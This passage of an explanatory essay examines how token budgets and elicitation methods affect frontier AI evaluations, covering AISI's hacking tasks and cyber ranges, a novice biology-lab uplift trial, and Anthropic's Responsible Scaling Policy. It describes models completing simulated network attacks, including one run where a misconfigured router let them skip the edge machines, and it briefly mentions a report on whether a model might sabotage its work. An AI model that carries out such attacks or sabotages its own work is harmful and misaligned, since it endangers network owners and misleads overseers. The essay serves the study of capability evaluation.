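Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using just 20 runs, each stopped at one million tokens, for a total of at most 20 million. The full evaluation uses five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of almost 27 billion. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most for dangerous capabilities.

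### From one score to a curve

If the score depends this much on the budget, it makes more sense to report a curve. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, define one in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Suppose attempt i ends with a score of sᵢ, which it first reached after κᵢ tokens. Its contribution to the curve at budget t is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

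The curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. If one attempt succeeds after 1 million tokens, a second succeeds after 20 million, and a third never succeeds, the curve rises to 33% at 1 million tokens and to 67% at 20 million.

One set of long runs therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget, if the model would have worked the same way under a lower limit. The score can never fall as the budget grows, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. This scoring is fair for a CTF but can be generous on other tests. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback and counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

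They compared the largest budget that evaluators usually allow on each benchmark with a still larger one. The last column here divides the average gain by the number of doublings:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
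| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both seem to rise little with a larger token budget. Nearly doubling the budget made almost no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on TerminalBench was small because the budget rose by only 37%; the gain per doubling was close to that on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

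These gains differ from the improvement of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks in AISI's July 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*, mainly because AISI started from fewer tokens. AISI measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million, while McFadyen and colleagues started at 7.3 million and 16 million, after the models had made most of their gains.

The 25% is also probably a relative increase. AISI gives a similar figure, 22%, for maths and academic tasks, where McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only about 12 percentage points over budget ranges at least as wide. A relative rise of 25% on the software benchmarks would be about 13 points, since final scores there were around two-thirds.

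On the medical benchmark HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. Medical questions offer few such checks. We therefore can't add the gains on hacking tasks to old scores in other fields.

All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving on AISI's CTFs at 50 million tokens. The larger budget gives a better estimate of what the models can do, but it doesn't show the most they can do.

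### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models never solved, or because it succeeds more often on tasks they sometimes solved. Under a token cap, it can also score higher by finishing the same work with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which rules out a single lucky success.
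- Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks.
- Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

Their regressions estimate how each changed from the oldest model to the newest, on tasks of average difficulty. The token changes below are calculated from their published coefficients:

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
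| AISI's CTFs | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability, because reductions in token use varied more between benchmarks. On the CTFs, though, the reductions were large. Even on the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the estimated number of output tokens fell by about 60% between the oldest model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, and the newest, Mythos Preview, released a year later.

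Newer models could therefore get more work done within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. But the cap also held them back more, because they could solve harder tasks if they had more tokens. Whether the cap exaggerates or understates progress depends on which effect is larger.

### How the cap changes the trend

The token cap makes progress on AISI's hacking tasks look slower than it is. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

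If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, a slope 60% steeper on a logarithmic scale would mean doubling every 2.9 months. Over a year, the horizon would then grow about 17-fold instead of about 6-fold. The actual doubling times may differ, because the 4.7-month figure comes from a longer period than the slope comparison.

With the larger token budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, while that of the best models at the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The gap between them widened from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5. Most of the steeper trend must therefore come from even older models that gained less from the extra tokens.

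Both frontier estimates are rough. The two-hour estimate looks low given Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more, probably because AISI took it from a trend line fitted to several models. The 14-hour estimate relies on extrapolation because it exceeds the length of any task in the suite as AISI described it in May. The finding that a larger budget makes the trend steeper is more reliable than either estimate.

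The effect arises partly because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time the task takes a human. A task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks that take a person an hour typically needed millions of tokens, so a fixed cap tends to cut off the longest tasks first. Token use varied widely, however, and Mythos Preview solved some very long tasks within 2.5 million tokens.

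Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues for separating two causes of growth in token use. Testers may let a model work longer on the same task, or the model may now be doing larger tasks. Giving a model more tokens for a 12-hour task than for a 10-minute one isn't special help, just as giving a person more time for the longer task wouldn't be.

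The evidence that this applies outside hacking is mixed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. It also found that performance eventually levels off for models from every period. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on the CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but saw little or no such pattern on the other three benchmarks. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

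The evidence is strong enough to conclude that a fixed cap affects generations of models differently. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) argues that a score at one level of spending is unsatisfactory if performance would keep rising with more, and says there is some reason to think new models gain most at high spending. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations under the same protocol across a wide range of budgets. AISI could then keep its 2.5-million-token series for continuity and publish results at other budgets beside it.

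That is harder to do for old results. In AISI's charts from April 2026, models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4 have scores only at 2.5 million tokens and only on the easier tasks. Scores on the harder tasks, with 50 million tokens, start with models from August 2025. Outside AISI, readers often can't tell what token budget was behind an old score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 gave no token limit.

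### Attacks on whole networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many connected steps. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would be too low to measure whether a model can finish one. The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

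A month later, AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6.

More tokens did not help every older model much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a budget of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, but its performance levelled off early, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to a lack of ability. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at most 10 million tokens, so how they would have done with 100 million is unknown.

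AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

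Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solution. A cap of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they finished, even though an ordinary criminal could easily afford $168.

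The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them. The test was also easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network, and no human defenders were watching. The results are therefore a lower bound on what these models can do against the network as built, and the models might have failed if it had been configured as intended.

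## A biology trial tied to the models of mid-2025

AISI could easily re-run its hacking tests with a larger token budget, but a test with human participants is much harder to repeat. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, spent eight weeks measuring whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Testing newer models the same way takes new participants and another eight weeks.

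### The trial and its result

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial of uplift, the extra success a person gets from access to a model. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The few earlier published studies of this kind in a physical laboratory were short or had at most ten participants.

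From June to August 2025 the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks. Three "core" tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, which removed one possible cause of under-elicitation.

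The success rates, some of them from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, were:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

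The first row shows the main result, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. The difference was four people against five, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed it, and it was not statistically significant. No difference on a single task was significant either when the analysis included everyone.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it uses much more of the data. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish.

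The trial was too small for its actual success rates. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large uplift in mid-2025, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

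### The participants did the eliciting

In the hacking tests, testers choose the scaffold, the tools and the token budget, but in this trial each participant decided which model to use, what to ask, whether to attach a photograph and when to distrust the answer. The 5.2% is therefore an average over 77 different ways of eliciting the models, most of them devised by people new to the subject.

Before assigning anyone to a group, Active Site gave all participants four hours of training in using language models. The training covered prompting, working with images and documents, and dealing with made-up answers, and it used general examples, none from the trial. After that, participants could use the models only during laboratory hours and could not study the tasks at home.

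These novices averaged 23 prompts a day, and their individual totals over the eight-week study ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Even the highest total was below the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at a hacking task. An agent's count is inflated because it includes text the agent rereads, but the novices still clearly used far less inference compute than a modern agent does. 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

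Heavier use of the models, measured by the number of tokens or images, did not predict success on cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and results, and suggest that using models well may require more skill than four hours of training provides.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions internal laboratory studies with the opposite result, in which novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no figures, so the disagreement is hard to interpret. Neither comparison randomised how much people used the models. Diligent people may use a model more and also do better work, while people who are stuck may ask it more questions. Settling the disagreement would take a trial that randomly gave some participants much more training than others.

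Novices also have trouble recognising a bad answer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have noticed the error and asked again. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

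### A second look at the transcripts

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If so, better models might not change much. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a re-examination of the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models' advice was a bigger part of the problem than it had seemed.

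A later analysis examined the DNA task, which starts with a choice that a person can make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

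If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the model group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because those who planned well may also have been better at the practical work. Even so, correcting one kind of mistake could have moved the model group from slightly behind the internet group's 18% to well ahead of it.

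According to the SecureBio and RAND team, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. If users need less skill to work with newer models, novices can elicit more of what the models can do, and uplift could grow faster than scores on biology questions.

However, the reanalysis can't replace a new trial. Testers can put an old question to a new model and grade the answer, but they can't know what the participant would have asked next or whether the participant would have carried out better advice correctly.

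### Why the old result can't serve as the comparison

If a group of novices with 2026 models achieved 15% on the core tasks, crediting the models with the whole increase from 5.2% in 2025 would assume that no other differences between the groups mattered. The new participants might have spent another year using chatbots every day, received better training, or simply been more able.

Any new trial needs its own internet group, recruited and randomised together with the people who get the models. The earlier internet group's 6.6% can't replace it, because that figure represents five successes among 76 people and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. A 2026 internet group might also do better or worse because of differences such as its recruits or better instructional videos.

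The 5.2% can't be attributed to any one model, because participants could switch between models from three companies or use several at once. Active Site also added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, while the trial was running. The result therefore describes the set of models available that summer. The trial can't be repeated with the same people and a new model, because they have now had eight weeks of practice.

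Running a new trial is expensive but feasible. Luca Righetti, another senior author, writing for METR (2026), puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four over a year. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and he counts four new frontier models that appeared while the trial was running. He proposes running trials about twice a year and using question sets for the releases in between. He adds that including another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants.

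A repeat of the trial would need more people to detect a smaller effect. The original plan was for about 75 people per group, enough to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. The same standard formula gives roughly 350 per group for detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce that number but make the results harder to compare with those from 2025.

### What evaluators use between trials

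Most biology testing relies on automated question sets, often with experts' scores for comparison. AISI has private biology and chemistry sets, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set, and by 2025 the best models exceeded that score by about 60%. In other tests, a model writes a laboratory plan, which AISI scores for feasibility, or explains why an experiment went wrong. AISI had some of the plans carried out in a laboratory to check the feasibility scores.

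Unlike the trial, these tests can be given to an old and a new model within days, with the same questions and under the same conditions, so evaluators can compare the answers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data and used it to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Automated testing leaves out the novice, and results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, show how much that can matter. The Hindustan Times article reports that experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices using models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices' use of older models may explain some of the gap between the last two results, but people apparently got much less out of the models than automated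 testing does.

Testers can also study novices without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with models as for people with only the internet. Both effects are far larger than the trial's estimate of about 1.4 for laboratory work. But novices with models did no better than the internet group on one long-form virology test.

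When models did worse than experts on these tests, a developer could cite that as a reason to think the risk was low. Now that models beat experts on most of the tests, Righetti argues that the scores alone are not enough to assess risk. They can show that a new model gives better advice than an old one, but not that a novice will succeed with it, which is close to what OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology covers.

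Expert predictions are a poor replacement too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results. The median forecast for the model group was 27%, about five times the actual rate, and the virologists' median was 40%. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted a rate of 7% for a repeat in 2026. Half of those forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given how far off the earlier ones had been. They made the new forecasts before SecureBio and RAND reported how much the models' advice had improved.

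### Laboratory trials with 2026 models

No one appears to have published results from a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, but Active Site seems to be running more trials. Its *Summer Humanities Fellow* advertisement sought people with less than two weeks of biology laboratory experience for four hours a day from 26 June to 21 August 2026, almost exactly the schedule of the first trial. Active Site then advertised another eight-week term for the autumn.

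If these are repeats of the trial, they could measure the uplift from 2026 models by comparison with a current internet group. To distinguish the effect of better models from the effect of better users, they would also need a group using the mid-2025 models, if the developers still offered them.

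## Anthropic's 2024 evaluations and their safety buffer

Outsiders exposed most of the under-elicitation described so far. In October 2024, Anthropic itself reported under-elicitation in tests it had used to decide how strongly to protect its models.

Anthropic ran the tests under the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2024 all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. A model would need the stronger protections of ASL-3 if it crossed a capability threshold, for instance by significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons.

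### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and reviewed how well it had followed the old one. Its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists four shortcomings. The two procedural ones were finishing its latest round of tests three days late and replacing the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy. The other two concern the quality of the tests.

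Anthropic reported that some evaluations left out "basic elicitation techniques" such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. For example, a model asked why an experiment failed can then rule out some of the options instead of picking one immediately.

With best-of-N, the model produces N answers, and a person, a program or another model chooses one to submit. This is stricter than pass@k because the model gets credit only if the chosen answer is correct.

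The last shortcoming was that the tests in one domain, which Anthropic did not name, "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer" in the old policy.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the missing techniques more mildly, saying that the company might have elicited "slightly better model performance" with them. In both places Anthropic concluded that the shortcomings posed minimal risk.

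### The sixfold buffer

The buffer was a safety margin measured in "effective compute", which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines by model performance. A sixfold increase in effective compute means that performance on the relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have from training the original model with six times the computing power. That improvement can come from more computing power or better training algorithms.

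A test with a sixfold buffer should trigger a warning while the model is still a factor of six below the dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's staff called the score that triggers the warning the "yellow line" and the dangerous capability the "red line". Outsiders had to guess how the two related. In a discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader suggested that "maybe" the yellow line was supposed to be at least a factor of six below the red line.

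The old testing schedule helps explain the size of the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The effective compute of a model in training could therefore grow fourfold between tests, which leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for better elicitation and mistakes. A finished model no longer gains training compute, so the whole factor of six is left for better elicitation.

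To set such an alarm, testers need to know what a model six times short of the threshold would score, before anyone has built a model that reaches it. They could extrapolate from the scores of smaller models, but not if those scores are all close to zero. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It thought this was acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

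### The dispute over under-elicitation

Anthropic wrote in its log, "we believe the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the new policy, rejects this, citing the missing techniques and Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus, a model from earlier that year. In that report, Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model, and that more fine-tuning and better prompts and scaffolds could raise its capabilities "quite substantially". Anthropic also suspected that its method for removing refusals had damaged some abilities or made them harder to elicit.

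An Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy replied with what he called a more precise version: "there was significant under-elicitation but the distance to the thresholds was large enough". The risk of crossing a threshold was therefore low even with better elicitation.

In the log, Anthropic had said that its measurements were probably about right. The employee instead conceded that they were too low and defended only the decision based on them. The critic had already accepted that decision, writing that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed the models over a threshold. By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed about very little except Anthropic's wording.

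The employee's version is more believable, but it depends entirely on the distance to the thresholds, and neither the log nor the announcement includes a figure for that distance. Anthropic wrote only that its methodology "still showed we were sufficiently far from the thresholds", a judgement based partly on the under-elicited tests.

The autonomy test in the Claude 3 Opus report shows how hard it was for outsiders to check the safety buffer. Anthropic used five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, and set the yellow line at passing half of them. A commenter on the post noted that five tasks are too few to show much about how far a model is from the line. If a model could pass half of all such tasks, it would pass two or fewer of a random five about 50% of the time, and in those cases Anthropic would record it as below the line.

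The scoring rule made the test more cautious, because a model passed a task if it succeeded in any one of ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt at every task would pass a given task 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and reach the yellow line 77% of the time. With only one attempt per task, it would reach the line less than 1% of the time. Anthropic later replaced the five tasks with others that it considered a stronger test.

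### How much the missing techniques were worth

When Anthropic made its disclosure, a rough method for comparing the missing techniques with a sixfold buffer already existed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converted the benefit of such techniques into training compute. The method takes a model trained with compute C, finds its score with the technique, and estimates the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need for the same score. The ratio C′/C is the technique's compute-equivalent gain.

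They ran no experiments and relied on results from other papers. Often they could only calculate a lower limit, from a case where a small model with the technique had beaten a larger one without it. Most of the techniques they assessed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. These are some examples:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
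| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | No change |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |

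By these estimates, either of the techniques Anthropic named could use up the whole buffer. If testers leave out a technique worth a factor of nine, a model that appears to be a factor of six below the yellow line's intended danger level is actually at 1.5 times that level. If the technique is worth a factor of three, the model is still a factor of two below it.

However, the figures for both techniques probably overstate what Anthropic's tests missed. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for chain of thought is too high, because the large model in the comparison had too little training for its size. They got much lower values with data from another set of models. The best-of-100 result depends on a checker trained on thousands of maths problems with known answers, and testers could not easily build one to judge advice on laboratory work, for example. Researchers also tend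 to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well.

The gains can't simply be multiplied either. Multiplying those from chain of thought and best-of-100 would give a factor of 234, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques brings diminishing returns. Their paper does show that common techniques could produce a gain as large as the buffer, so Anthropic needed to measure their effect on its own tests before it could rely on a factor of six.

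These estimates are for 2023 models. Reasoning models already use chain of thought, so adding the old gain from it to their scores would count the same improvement twice. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements together were worth about a threefold increase in effective compute per year. This is lower than many of the single gains in the table, presumably because it describes average progress rather than the best result on a favourable benchmark. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* says that even threefold might be too high.

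### From three months to six

The new policy extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The shorter interval also caused the three-day delay, which the teams used to improve their elicitation.

METR faced this trade-off when it had about two weeks to test o1-preview and adapt a scaffold to it. But a longer interval between evaluations also gives elicitation more time to improve before anyone checks. At a threefold gain per year, post-training adds a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Combined with a fourfold increase in training, the total is 5.3 after three months, just within the old sixfold buffer, and 6.9 after six, which exceeds it.

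The 2024 policy replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement that Anthropic show a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training and fine-tune them at least to follow instructions, use tools and not refuse. They also had to consider the scaffolds and expert prompts that a realistic attacker would have, and make an informal forecast of how much scores would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round. Anthropic described such effects as very difficult to estimate.

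Under the new rules, a model could need a full assessment even if its weights had not changed. Anthropic would run a quick preliminary check on new and existing models, then a full assessment if effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of elicitation improvements had accumulated. It used calendar time for the second condition because it could not measure the improvements themselves. Anthropic linked to the paper by Davidson and colleagues and called a better metric "an ongoing area of research".

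Elapsed time is a crude measure of how outdated a score is, because elicitation doesn't improve at a steady rate. A much better scaffold can appear the week after a test. But the rule did account for old scores going out of date even when the model hasn't changed.

The critic objected that Anthropic promised only to run the preliminary checks "routinely". If it ran one every two months, it might check a model after five and a half months, find the assessment not yet due, and not check again until seven and a half months. He thought six months was acceptable for now, but less so once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up.

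### AI Lab Watch's criticism in 2025

The next year, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety work, raised the problem of unexplained distances again in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Its main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported strong results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

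OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability because its models did not do well enough on professional-level CTFs. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have concerned it. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant or which tests had decided the matter. It also stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, to which it had applied stronger safeguards, but this comparison does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe.

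The post also questioned the companies' elicitation. Its clearest example uses part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks:

| Tester | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 0.21 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.24 |
| METR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 0.51 |

In Anthropic's tests, the new model scored 0.03 higher than the old one. Anthropic's and METR's scores for the old model differ by 0.30, ten times as much. Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's but did not explain why. The post's author assumed that Anthropic had elicited the model less well, but allowed that there might be a good reason. The time limits or the scoring could also have differed, so the 0.30 gap may not be due to under-elicitation alone. Still, the gap means that nobody could tell from Anthropic's report what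 Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored under METR's conditions, which would have been more useful for judging risk.

Another weakness was that Anthropic and OpenAI gave models a single attempt at each AI research task. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. Google DeepMind first scored its one test of AI research the same way and got about 0.15. When it recalculated the result to allow for several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

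Some of this criticism depends on which threat a test represents. Allowing several attempts is realistic for AI research, where a developer can run the work repeatedly and keep the best version, but not for every kind of attack. The post's author acknowledged that the examples were chosen to show poor elicitation because the companies published too little for a systematic review. The examples therefore can't be used to estimate how much developers under-elicit on average.

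When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it considered its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, "saturated" and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous ability. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning its earlier judgement. A reader who saw only the later report would have taken the result as reassuring.

### The 2026 rewrite and current practice

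In February 2026 Anthropic released a third, completely rewritten version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it alone paused to add safeguards, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies much less on fixed test scores. In the July 2026 update, the company writes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The main text contains no buffer in effective compute and none of the minimum elicitation requirements from 2024. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with each model's evaluation results, the safeguards in place, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks.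 GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these reports go further than system cards because they assess the overall level of risk.

This addresses part of AI Lab Watch's complaint, since Anthropic now has to explain its reasoning as well as report its scores. But unlike a written argument, the sixfold buffer had the advantage of being a number that Anthropic could miss. The company disclosed the problem in 2024 because its tests had not met a requirement it had set for itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal view of the rewrite, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments".

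Risk Reports cover every model that is publicly available on a given date, so they include an older model for as long as Anthropic offers it. Anthropic has to present evidence about such a model in each report, but it doesn't have to run new tests. The main text contains no direct replacement for the 2024 rule that six months of better elicitation calls for a new assessment.

Comparisons with earlier models still matter under the new policy, because Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model between Risk Reports that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. The policy sets no common protocol for this comparison. If Anthropic compared a new score with an old one from a weaker scaffold, it would probably overestimate the improvement and publish an analysis it didn't strictly need. It could also miss a real improvement if it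 kept an old protocol that suited the older model better, as METR's basic scaffold did in the case of o1-preview.

The argument that Anthropic's employee made in 2024 has also become harder to repeat. When models were far below the thresholds, Anthropic could get elicitation badly wrong and still make the right decision. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But it said, as it had in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, that confidently ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. For Opus 4.6, it no longer relied on the capability assessment alone and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

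## Whether to re-run old models or keep their scores

When a test improves, evaluators can run their old models again, leave the old scores as they are, or look for some way to connect old and new. The seven cases so far ended up in different places:

| Case | What changed | Old model re-tested? | Which way its score moved |
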